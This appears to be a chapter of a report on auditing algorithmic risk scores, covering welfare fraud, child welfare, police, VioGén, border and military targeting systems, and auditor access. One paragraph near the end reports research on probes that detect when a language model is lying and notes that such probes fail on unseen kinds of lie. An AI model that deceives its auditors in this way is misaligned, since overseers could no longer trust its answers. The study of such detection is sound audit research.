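| Women's risks | Half 60%, half 10% | Half 80%, half 40% |
| Cut-off for men | 50% | 50% |
| Cut-off for women | 50% | 30% |
| Success rate for men | 90% | 60% |
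| Success rate for women | 60% | 60% |

Office A applies the same rule to everyone but fails the outcome test, because the men it checks have much higher risks than the women. Office B passes, although it checks women with a 40 percent risk but not men with the same risk. This happens because the success rate is an average over everyone checked, while unfair treatment shows up among the people close to the cut-off.

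In Sweden the test would suggest that the model was biased against women, because its precision was lower for them. It would also suggest that the model favoured people of foreign background, even though it was 2.5 times as likely to pick them. Precision alone is not enough to support either conclusion, but the one about women is persuasive because the random sample also supports it.

An auditor can improve the test by comparing only people whose scores were just above the cut-off. In Office B, the women nearest the cut-off have errors 40 percent of the time and the men 60 percent, which shows that women were selected at a lower likelihood of error than men. This comparison requires each person's score as well as the outcome, and the Swedish records had no scores.

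### Separating the score from staff judgement

In Sweden a high enough score triggered an investigation automatically, so a list of the people the model selected shows what the model did. In many other systems, staff see the score and then decide. Records from those systems show the combined result, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups can't tell whether it came from the software, the staff or both.

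Staff may pay attention to some scores and not others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of discussions between child welfare workers. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If a model gave one group's children slightly higher scores throughout, the records would therefore show little effect on most of them. An auditor with only the records might conclude that the model was unbiased, while one with only matched pairs might overestimate how many families the bias affected.

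Some systems build this difference into the screen. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child abuse or neglect. It displays a default decision to investigate the highest-risk reports. If the score is between 1 and 12 and all the children are at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do, according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). For a family whose children are all at least seven, a rise from 12 to 13 removes the default, while a rise from 8 to 9 changes only the number on the screen.

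The most reliable way to isolate the effect of a score is to show it to staff for a randomly chosen set of cases and withhold it for the rest. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, but changed little for lower-risk children. The study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. An outsider can't run such a trial without the agency, but can ask whether one exists.

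Records from before and after a system's introduction are easier to get, but can answer a similar question less reliably. Rittenhouse (2026) compared decisions before and after Allegheny County introduced its tool, and found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. An audit of the scores alone could not have shown that, because it would not have covered how staff decided without them. Other changes made at the same time can distort the comparison, so an auditor should check what else the agency changed that year.

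If an agency will release only one table, the auditor should ask for counts of cases by score, group, staff decision and outcome, with the randomly chosen cases listed separately. The auditor could then see how often staff overrode the software at each score and for each group, and use the random cases to see what staff missed. The agency can combine neighbouring scores where counts are small, so that nobody can identify a family or a claimant, but it should keep scores on either side of the cut-off separate.

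## Systems that rank threats: from public scores to secret ones

Few operators of threat-ranking systems publish how many cases received each score and how those cases turned out. Anyone can download the scores of software flaws, but a woman in Spain may not know what level of danger the police have judged her to be in, and people on a military target list may never learn that the list exists. When operators don't publish case counts, the audits outsiders can still do depend mostly on how much of the ranking they can see.

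### Scores that anyone can download

FIRST, the association of security teams that runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), publishes a new score for every listed software flaw each day and keeps the old scores. An auditor can therefore compare the scores from a past date with the flaws attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. FIRST did this with the scores of 1 October 2023, when sensors recorded attacks on 3,852 of 139,473 flaws in the following month.

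| Rule for choosing what to repair | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of repairs that were of attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating of 7 or more out of 10 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS score of 0.1 or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A security team that prioritized by severity would have fixed about 80,000 flaws to cover 3,170 of the ones attackers targeted. With EPSS, it would have fixed about 3,800 to cover about 2,430. An auditor can also check whether the scores work as probabilities. If they do, attackers should target about one in ten of the flaws that score close to 0.1.

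Both checks depend on someone noticing the attacks. EPSS learns from sensor records, and FIRST grades it on the same kind of records. Many of these sensors recognise an attack only if someone has already written a description of it. Suppose attackers exploit 50 flaws in a month, 40 of them over networks with sensors and 10 through infected files that no sensor examines. A model trained on earlier records will tend to give the 40 high scores and the 10 low ones. Judged by the sensor records, it has found every exploited flaw, but it has missed a fifth of them.

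The US cybersecurity agency's public list of exploited flaws is a partly independent check on EPSS. EPSS uses this list as an input, so the auditor has to take each flaw's score from the day before the agency listed it. Investigators sometimes discover that an attack began months before anyone noticed, and the auditor can then look up in the archive how EPSS rated the flaw at the time. These cases provide some of the best evidence available about attacks that sensors missed.

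Security teams also use software to rank alerts, the warnings from their monitoring tools. Those rankings aren't public, but a company can run a harmless simulated attack on its own network and see where the resulting alert ranks. An outsider can buy the product and run the same test. MITRE, a US research organisation, tests commercial security products by re-enacting the methods of known attackers.

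Synthetic attacks can contain accidental signs that they are synthetic. In the late 1990s a US laboratory created a widely used set of simulated network traffic for testing attack detectors. Mahoney and Chan (2003) found that in some of its attack messages, a routine counter held values that never appeared in the normal traffic. A detector could score well by spotting those values but would then fail on a real network. An auditor can check for this problem by sending harmless synthetic activity through the same equipment. If the tool ranks that activity highly too, it is probably reacting to the test set-up.

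Real alerts avoid the problem but need a reference standard. Microsoft has released about a million security incidents that its customers' analysts labelled as real attacks, harmless activity or false alarms. An auditor can use them to measure how often a tool agrees with analysts, but not how often the analysts were wrong.

### Released and leaked police predictions

In 2017 Chicago's police published their Strategic Subject List, a file of almost 400,000 people whom an algorithm had scored from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or attacker. The published file left out names but included most of the algorithm's inputs, such as arrests and previous gunshot injuries. Asher and Arthur (2017), in The New York Times, used it to estimate how much each input affected the scores. Age mattered most and gang membership hardly at all. Their model is more convincing than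 The Markup's model of Amazon's rankings, because The Markup lacked important inputs that Amazon had.

Without names, no outsider could check whether people with high scores were later shot. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), RAND researchers who had the police's cooperation, followed the 426 people on an early version of the list. These people were no more or less likely than similar people to be victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Officers may have used the list to look for suspects. If so, the ranking helped cause the arrests that would seem to confirm it. The police replied that the study covered an early model they had since replaced. They stopped using the scores in 2019.

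PredPol's software predicted where crime would happen, in squares 500 feet on each side. The Markup and Gizmodo found its predictions on an unsecured server and in 2021 published an analysis of 5.9 million of them, covering 38 police forces. The journalists matched the squares to census areas and compared who lived in the areas with the most and the fewest predictions. In most places, the heavily targeted areas had more Black, Latino and poor residents. PredPol's chief executive called the data erroneous and incomplete, and said the software used crimes reported by victims and no information about race.

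The leak shows whose neighbourhoods the software singled out, but not whether it exaggerated the crime there. If people in one area report more burglaries, an accurate forecast will also send more police there. To find out whether police records distort such forecasts, an auditor needs a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016) used a national health survey to estimate drug use in Oakland, California, and ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on the city's drug arrests. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. PredPol said it did not predict drug crimes, so the simulation shows how biased records can mislead this kind of algorithm, but not how the company's customers used it.

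In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. Fewer than 100, or about 0.4 percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. That rate may still be better than chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 prediction squares, so if one crime of the right type happens in the town during a shift, a square picked at random will contain it 0.15 percent of the time. Even so, the predictions may have been useless to officers, who would have found nothing on more than 99 percent of visits.

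Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that better statistics can't fix such systems, because officials' past choices shape any data about people. It calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Its argument is strongest where the only record of an offence is a police decision, such as an arrest, and weaker for risk scores in general. In Allegheny County, for instance, Rittenhouse found that a child-welfare score had narrowed racial gaps in staff decisions.

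### VioGén: a rating without released scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use VioGén to rate the danger she faces. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version then in use. An officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software weighted them, added them up and converted the total into one of five risk levels. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases.

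The designers of an earlier version of VioGén chose its thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. Eticas concluded from this that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the police have the resources to handle. Eticas's own figures don't support a fixed quota. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from 5.8 to 12.9 percent, although Eticas describes the distribution as stable.

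Eticas had been asking the interior ministry for access since 2018. Without any scores, it used a public court record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. It kept the deaths from 2009 to 2019 outside Catalonia and the Basque Country, which don't use VioGén. In 126 of these 475 cases, the woman had previously reported the man.

The audit says that 73 percent of the women had never reported him, but on one page it gives the total number of deaths as 347. With that total, the share would be 64 percent. A later page shows that 347 is the number of women who had not reported, and 347 out of 475 is indeed 73 percent. The page with the lower total therefore contains a slip, and the percentage is right. (The two groups add up to 473, so two deaths are unaccounted for.)

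This finding shows how many women the police never reach, but not how well VioGén rates those who come forward. The lack of a police report also isn't enough to support Eticas's inference that most of these killings were sudden rather than the end of a long history of abuse. In a survey the audit cites, only 21.7 percent of women who had suffered such violence had reported it.

### A false negative that doesn't use the score

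To measure VioGén's mistakes, Eticas defined a false negative as a woman who had reported the man, had received no protection and was then killed. By this definition, 71 of the 126 women, or 56 percent, were false negatives. Eticas counted the other 55 as correctly identified but insufficiently protected.

The court data record whether each woman had a protection order, but not the risk level VioGén gave her. Judges, not VioGén, decide on restraining orders, as Elia (2026) points out in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*. Eticas would therefore count a woman as the software's mistake if VioGén rated her risk as high but a judge refused the order, and as a success if VioGén rated her risk as low but a judge granted it.

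The two decisions are related, because judges see the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a woman police rated low-risk in 2018. She asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of the rating. Seven months later he killed both girls. Her case would not appear in Eticas's data, because the court record covers only women who died.

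The audit's most striking finding is that women without children were less likely than mothers to have a protection order. Of the 21 women without children who had reported, 6 had an order (29 percent), compared with 48 of 100 mothers (48 percent). Eticas reports this as a 44 percent difference, which it calculated by dividing the 19-point gap by the overall rate. It says that VioGén "systematically assigned lower risk scores" to women without children, although elsewhere it acknowledges that its data also reflect judges' decisions.

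The gap could be due to chance, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15 and Eticas compared five groupings. In the audit's other figures, mothers of under-age children had an order in 44 percent of cases, while those whose children had all grown up had one in 56 percent, so there is no sign there that judges or police took more care because there were young children to protect.

A larger sample would still have this problem because the data include only women who died. They leave out women whom an order saved and women who were never in danger. In a hypothetical case, 100 mothers and 100 women without children would all die without protection. The system treats both groups alike and protects 50 women in each.

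| | Mothers | Women without children |
|---|---|---|
| In mortal danger | 100 | 100 |
| Protected | 50 | 50 |
| Saved by protection | 20 | 40 |
| Killed despite protection | 30 | 10 |
| Killed without protection | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the dead who had protection | 38% | 17% |

In this example, protection works better for women without children, perhaps because, with no shared children, they can avoid the man completely. An auditor who had data only on the deaths would wrongly conclude that the system overlooks these women.

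Eticas presents its analysis as an assessment of the H-scale, a set of homicide risk indicators. But police began using it in March 2019, after nearly all of the deaths in the data, so the audit can't show how well the scale works.

The H-scale's published accuracy deserves scrutiny for another reason. Its developers report that it catches 84 percent of homicides and correctly clears 60 percent of other cases. If a share m of the women will be killed, then

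share of flagged women who will be killed = 0.84m / (0.84m + 0.40(1 − m))

The developers report that 19 percent of flagged women would be killed, which is consistent with a sample in which about one woman in ten had been killed. VioGén's lead psychologist told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report is actually killed. At that rate, only one in roughly 4,800 flagged women would be killed, and the scale would flag about 40 percent of all cases. In October 2026 the ministry counted 14,037 cases "of special relevance", its category for possibly lethal violence, or 13 percent of active cases. The rule in use is apparently stricter than the published one, so it probably catches fewer than 84 percent of homicides.

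Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the start, argues that people should judge it on new assaults because homicides are so rare. Assaults give an auditor far more cases, but the police know only about the ones that women report. Martínez, García and colleagues faced this problem with women born abroad, who seemed to suffer fewer repeat assaults but may just have been less likely to return to the police. The researchers therefore looked at deaths, which come to light whether or not a woman reports again. Between 2015 and 2021, killings after an earlier report were five times as common among women born abroad as among those born in Spain. Women born abroad may be more likely to make a first report, which could explain part of the difference, but the finding still casts doubt on their low number of repeat assaults.

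### Deaths with the rating attached

Journalists and officials have sometimes obtained the risk ratings of women who were later killed. An article in The New York Times, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that at least 247 women had been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

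Most women who report get such a rating, so this is less damning than it sounds. If the ratings were worthless, the women killed would have about the same mix of levels as the other women who report.

| Deaths | Rated low or negligible | All active cases rated low or negligible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting | 93% | 94% (2015) |
| 98 killings in the judicial review | 56% | 83% (2024) |
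| Last 4 women killed in the Madrid region, from October 2025 | 75% | 84% (all Spain, October 2026) |

The 2014 deaths, from a leaked document that AlgorithmWatch cites, are what one would expect from a rating with no value, but 15 cases are too few to prove it. The Madrid figure, from the Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, rests on only four. The judicial review is the most informative. From its figures, a woman rated medium or higher was almost four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower:

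(43/17) / (55/83) ≈ 3.8

This is a rough estimate. The 98 killings span years in which the mix of ratings changed, and the reviewers may not have chosen them at random. Police also protect women with higher ratings more closely, which should make the rating look less accurate than it is. Still, the estimate can be used to answer a question that Eticas's data could not, because it uses the ratings and compares the women who were killed with other women who reported.

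It is unclear what counts as a miss in VioGén, Spain's system for rating the risk of domestic violence. The BBC described a woman named Lina whom police had rated at medium risk and who died three weeks later. Her rating was higher than most women's, so the system had identified her as at risk, but the protection that came with that rating was not enough.

### What the interviews add

Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation, also interviewed 31 women who had been through the system between 2019 and 2021, and seven lawyers answered a survey. This part of the audit covers how a frightened person's account is converted into answers on a 35-item form, which data on scores and deaths cannot show.

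One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought the risk score was the distance in metres a man had to keep from her. About a third had never learned their risk level. A migrant woman said that officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where police recorded the case and VioGén rated her risk as high. The two visits are close to an accidental matched pair, since the woman and the violence were the same but the officers were different. No audit of the software could find the first visit, because the officers left no record of it.

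The interviews can show that such failures happen, but not how often. The women came from the foundation's network and, as Eticas says, don't represent all survivors. More than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire. The audit reports this as "poor or biased inputs in 80% of the cases", which overstates the finding, because an officer can still tick the right box when a woman finds a question confusing. To measure errors, an auditor would need to compare recordings of the officers' interviews with the completed forms.

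### The ministry's reasons, and later changes

The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency authority, sets out why the ministry refused Eticas's later request for documents and anonymised data. The ministry said that the data were sensitive, that many cases were still before the courts and that someone might identify the women. It also said it could not judge the reliability of the "supposed" external audit or where its data came from. It argued that VioGén was a mere algorithm, not artificial intelligence, and that the ministry had never been required to assess the system's effects on data protection because the system dated from 2007.

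The authority ordered the ministry to hand over only the technical description, which the ministry had already said it could release. The authority had no power to demand audits that the ministry said didn't exist, and Eticas had not appealed the ministry's refusal to release the data.

In a separate case, the journalism foundation Civio asked for the questionnaire and the instructions for using it. The ministry replied that violent men could learn how to defeat the protection, and in October 2023 the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno accepted this argument as a precaution. The risk is plausible for the weights, since a man who knew them might hide the factors that counted most. It is less convincing for the questions, because police read them to every woman who reports, people involved in developing VioGén had published them in doctoral theses, and Eticas had included the form in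 an annex to its 2022 audit.

The system has changed a good deal since the audit. Police have used a new version, VioGén-2, since October 2024, and the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) announced that a new protocol would take effect on 1 July 2025. The trade union CCOO says the protocol abolished the lowest level, "not appreciated", which Eticas and many survivors had criticised. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) links the overhaul to questions about the system's effectiveness, but there is no evidence that Eticas's audit in particular caused it.

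Abolishing a level doesn't by itself give anyone more protection. In 2021 the two lowest levels together made up 87.1 percent of cases. In October 2026, 83.7 percent of the 106,992 active cases were at low risk, according to Elia. López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review that month because only 1 percent of cases were rated high or extreme. A small share at the top isn't evidence of error, though. Judging whether it is too small would require the ministry to publish how many women at each level were later attacked.

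Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings. The ministry will need to compare these attacks with cases that did not end in one. Even if nine in ten killers were jealous, jealousy would help to rank cases only if it were less common among the other men women report.

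### RisCanvi: more data, similar limits

In 2024 Eticas audited RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to rate prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. The ratings can affect whether a prisoner gets leave or parole. Eticas again interviewed people who had dealt with the system, this time prisoners and staff, but it also had public data on prisoners and reoffending. It found no robust relationship between risk factors, behaviour and scores, and concluded that RisCanvi was neither fair nor reliable.

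These data suit an audit better than a list of deaths because they include people who didn't reoffend. But prisoners with high ratings are more likely to stay in prison, so nobody learns what they would have done on parole. RisCanvi's full version combines 43 factors, and a factor can look unrelated to the result because others offset it. An auditor who could rerun the formula would have much stronger evidence than one who only looks for patterns in published data.

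### Border and immigration screening

An outsider can't safely send matched pairs of invented travellers through a border check, since lying on a visa application is usually an offence. Most of what is known about these systems comes from lawsuits, inspectors and released documents.

From 2015 the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. A government inspector described the tool in 2017, and campaigners later learned that it used a secret list of nationalities. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sued, arguing that refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more refusals. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the hearing and without accepting the claims, so no court ruled on it. Outsiders never learned how much nationality had affected the ratings.

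Another Home Office tool recommends which migrants' cases officials should act on. Documents that Privacy International obtained in 2024, after a long freedom-of-information dispute, show that officials had to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The department withheld further details because it said people could use them to get around immigration controls. The documents are good evidence that the design encourages officials to accept recommendations, but outsiders can't tell how often they do or what happens when they do.

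The most complete outside evidence comes from New York. US immigration officers use a tool that rates whether someone is dangerous or likely to abscond, and until 2017 it could also recommend release. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained records through a freedom-of-information lawsuit showing that the New York office released about 47 percent of the people rated low-risk from 2013 to mid-2017, but only about 3 percent over the next two years. Reuters reported that the agency had changed the software to remove the release recommendation. Because the records included the risk ratings, the agency could not easily attribute the drop to arrests of more dangerous people. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to assess people individually.

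### Military target lists

Almost everything the public knows about systems that rank people as military targets comes from leaks and anonymous sources. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the US National Security Agency about SKYNET, a program that scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan by how closely their movements and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved meeting militants.

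The slides included error rates, so outsiders could estimate how many people the program would wrongly flag. At one setting, it missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people, or about 99,000 of 55 million phone users. A better version wrongly flagged 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 people. These rates are uncertain because the agency had tested the program on only a handful of known couriers. The slides don't show that anyone was attacked because of a score.

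Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, who believed that American forces had tried to kill him, sued the US government. Both needed evidence that only the government had. In 2018 a judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he could not plausibly show that he was on a list of people to be killed. Kareem's claim survived at first, but the government invoked state secrets, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks.

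In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, based on accounts from six intelligence officers. The officers said it gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. The number of suspects depended on where commanders set the threshold. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using a system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts verify each target independently.

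According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a few hundred of its results and finding about 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. But a lower threshold would probably have increased the errors, and the army judged the results against its own intelligence. Outsiders can't repeat the check or find out what the threshold was on a given day or whom analysts removed from the list. The EU AI Act doesn't give them access either, because it doesn't cover military systems.

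Outsiders can still investigate the strikes. Airwars, a British organisation, uses local reports, photographs and the names that families publish to identify civilians killed in bombings. Its records can show who died and sometimes who else was in the building. Like the Spanish court data, they don't show what score a person had, or whether a score played any part in the decision.

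## Whether the answers can be trusted, and what more access would add

After an operator agrees to an audit, the two sides still have to decide how much the auditor may see. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough, and they usually assume that the operator replies honestly.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss too much. A chatbot that accepts free text has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a triage chatbot fails only when a patient uses an unusual abbreviation for a drug, the auditor may never try it. Although queries can show that a failure exists, no finite number of them can rule one out. With "white-box" access to the model's internal values, a program can work out which changes to a message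 push the model towards a failure, and use this to search for failures directly. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, the organisation's own test results and details of how it uses the system.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs black-box audits for a living, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever has to fix it should find the faulty part. Someone paid to do both would have a reason to look for problems they could fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of tests for unequal treatment, she doesn't care how it reasons. The US health-care study by Obermeyer and colleagues supports her argument, because they found the racial bias by examining scores and patient records.

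Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least query access, but they add that it is not always enough. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since that minimum can be too little for a rigorous audit.

O'Neil disagrees with Casper and colleagues partly because they define a black-box audit differently. O'Neil uses all the historical data on real people that a company or regulator can supply, and says she does not rely on invented inputs. Casper and colleagues would count much of that data as outside-the-box access. Her defence of black-box audits therefore doesn't extend to an outsider who can only submit made-up patients.

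They disagree about whether an auditor needs to know the cause of a problem. O'Neil is right that a bad ranking harms a hospital's patients whatever caused it. But whether a system is lawful sometimes depends on the cause. A welfare agency that uses ethnic origin to raise people's scores may be discriminating directly, while one whose neutral criteria give higher scores to more people of one origin may be discriminating indirectly, which it can try to justify. An auditor who has to distinguish the two needs to know what information the system uses.

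### What more queries and deeper access each add

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested how much access matters. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took a person's group and four other numbers as inputs and answered yes or no. The researchers made some classifiers treat the two groups almost equally and others treat them very unequally.

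A second neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor. It used a set of queries and the classifier's answers to estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they knew and tested it on 253 others. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the probe, and its access to the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the yes-or-no answers. Greater access added the raw score, then the values inside the classifier's three hidden layers.

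More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can calculate it without looking inside. These figures come from the best of 64 runs for each setting, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse.

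The result depends on drawing the queries from the same population used to calculate the true gap, as Goyal and colleagues did. Audits of triage systems rarely meet this condition. An outsider auditing a welfare office, for example, doesn't have the claims it receives and must invent test claims.

Suppose the office's software ignores sex but selects 20 percent of claims with irregular wages and 5 percent of the others. Among real claimants, irregular wages are more common for women than for men. The auditor doesn't know this and gives irregular wages to half the invented claimants of each sex.

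| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claims with irregular wages | 60% | 20% | |
| Real claims selected | 14% | 8% | 6 points |
| Invented claims with irregular wages | 50% | 50% | |
| Invented claims selected | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |

A million queries would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong answer. Reading the code wouldn't help either, because it contains the rule about wages but not the number of women with irregular wages. The auditor needs the real claims, or at least the share of people in each group who have irregular wages.

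### Answers given only to the auditor

Cen and Alur's assurance that query results match a system's behaviour in practice holds only if the operator answers honestly. They leave to future work how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the system in use. An operator could run a different version for the auditor, or recognise the auditor's account and treat its cases differently. A hospital could also give the auditor a different version by accident, if its test copy lacks last month's update.

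In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 classifiers of the same kind to measure how well an auditor could spot false answers. Half the time, the developer gave the probe the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to be similar to the real one but lead to the opposite answer. The probe had to judge whether the response was genuine. The researchers scored it by how often it would rate a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

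With only the predicted label, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, just as "level 3" looks the same for any patient. Adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layers raised it by about 0.11 more. Even with all of this, an auditor would score only about 0.69, averaged over all the settings. The developer in this experiment supplied genuine internal values for the swapped input, but a real developer might falsify those too.

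Access to internals helped more with large language models. The researchers trained probes to recognise when a model was lying. On average, a probe with access to one hidden layer did better with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did with 3,000. This supports Casper and colleagues. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, so an auditor could not rely on such a probe to clear a triage chatbot.

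The label-only probe had nothing to compare an answer with. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that auditors need a second source that the operator doesn't control. Fairwashing is making an unfair system look fair during an audit. An operator that knows the queries and the fairness measure can return answers that pass, and an auditor with no other source can't tell them from a fair system's answers.

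Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It gave women a positive prediction 24 percent as often as men. In the version shown to the auditor, changing about 32 percent of women's negative predictions to positive was enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The auditor had 750 queries and used 127 to compare the audit version with the version ordinary users saw. The comparison caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time, even though the auditor could match the two sources only by guessing people's sex from their names. With about 340 comparisons, detection was almost certain.

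An auditor who finds that two data sources disagree should report the difference and ask for an explanation before alleging fraud, because a technical fault can cause such a mismatch. During the 2024 European elections, for example, researchers found that TikTok's official data channel and its public interface gave different results.

### Checking the answers from outside

An auditor of a public product can send unannounced queries. For example, someone testing a health chatbot through an official test channel can also send the same cases from ordinary accounts and compare the answers. Sending unannounced queries to a hospital's own system is rarely safe or legal. Another customer of the hospital's supplier may be willing to run the cases on its copy of the system, but that copy may have different settings.

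The auditor can also compare the test copy's answers with the software's recommendations for real patients. If patients volunteer their medical records, the auditor can enter the recorded details into the test copy and see whether it gives the same level. The records have to include the software's original recommendation, because a nurse may have overridden it.

Conventional software should give the same answer to the same inputs, so even one unexplained mismatch is worth pursuing. If the test copy gives a false answer in a share r of cases, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen records is

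1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

An auditor needs 59 records to have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who changes 5 percent of answers, and 299 if the operator changes 1 percent. This works only if the operator does not know in advance which records the auditor will use.

A language model may give different answers to the same question without any dishonesty by the operator, so the auditor has to allow for some mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that the auditor must not take the expected rate of mismatches from the operator. An operator who had changed 10 percent of the answers could otherwise claim that 10 percent always differ.

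An auditor can check whether a system changed for the audit by submitting the same cases before announcing the audit, during it and some months later. If results improve just after the announcement and then get worse again, the operator should explain why. But stable results are weak evidence of honesty, because an operator that always uses a special version for testing would produce them too.

### What code can and cannot settle

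Someone who distrusts a system's answers may hope to resolve their doubts by reading its code. X has published much of the code for its recommender, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 release. It contains about 615,000 lines, so they started with the finished feed and worked backwards, tracing each decision until they found its source or could follow it no further in the published code.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where they could trace X's published code no further. The models that score posts run on services that the release does not include. The 30 weights that combine the models' predictions are all set to zero in the published code, and X fills in the real values elsewhere. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam, and the code shows a filter that removes those posts, but not what counts as spam or whether the filter is switched on. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components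 into four classes, from fully inspectable to visible by name only. They placed the models that rank posts and the labels that determine what gets filtered in the two least inspectable classes. One of the few rules they could read in full removes posts more than 48 hours old from the main ranking.

Some of the code X published no longer runs. In 2023 the code quadrupled the scores of posts from paying, verified users when ranking them for their followers, and doubled them for everyone else. In the 2025 release, those boosts are either gone or in parts that no longer run. Verification is still an input to the ranking model, but its weight isn't public. An auditor who searched the files without checking which parts run could report a rule that X had already dropped.

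An outsider also can't confirm that the published code is the code in use. In 2023 Elon Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy had received only two substantial updates by the time of Bekavac and Mayer's audit. Their audit does not cover the rewritten version X published in January 2026.

Code can be far more useful when a system is simpler than X's. CNAF, the French family benefits fund, uses software to rank recipients' files by the risk of a large overpayment. In January 2026 it published the code of its new model. It had previously refused to do so, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that is challenging the software in court with other organisations.

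CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model as a logistic regression, which has the general form

risk = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ))

Each xᵢ is a fact about the household, and bᵢ is the published weight of that fact. An outsider can calculate the score of an invented household on their own computer, then change one fact and calculate it again. If CNAF really uses the published code, this amounts to query access without a test channel that the operator could tamper with.

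The code showed what the formula contains. CNAF left out sex, nationality and address, but kept facts such as whether someone's partner is out of work and whether the household receives certain benefits. Reading the code could not settle whether using these inputs is lawful. La Quadrature du Net argues in a court filing, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), that some inputs relate to protected traits and raise people's scores, which it calls direct discrimination. According to the filing, CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate people's benefits.

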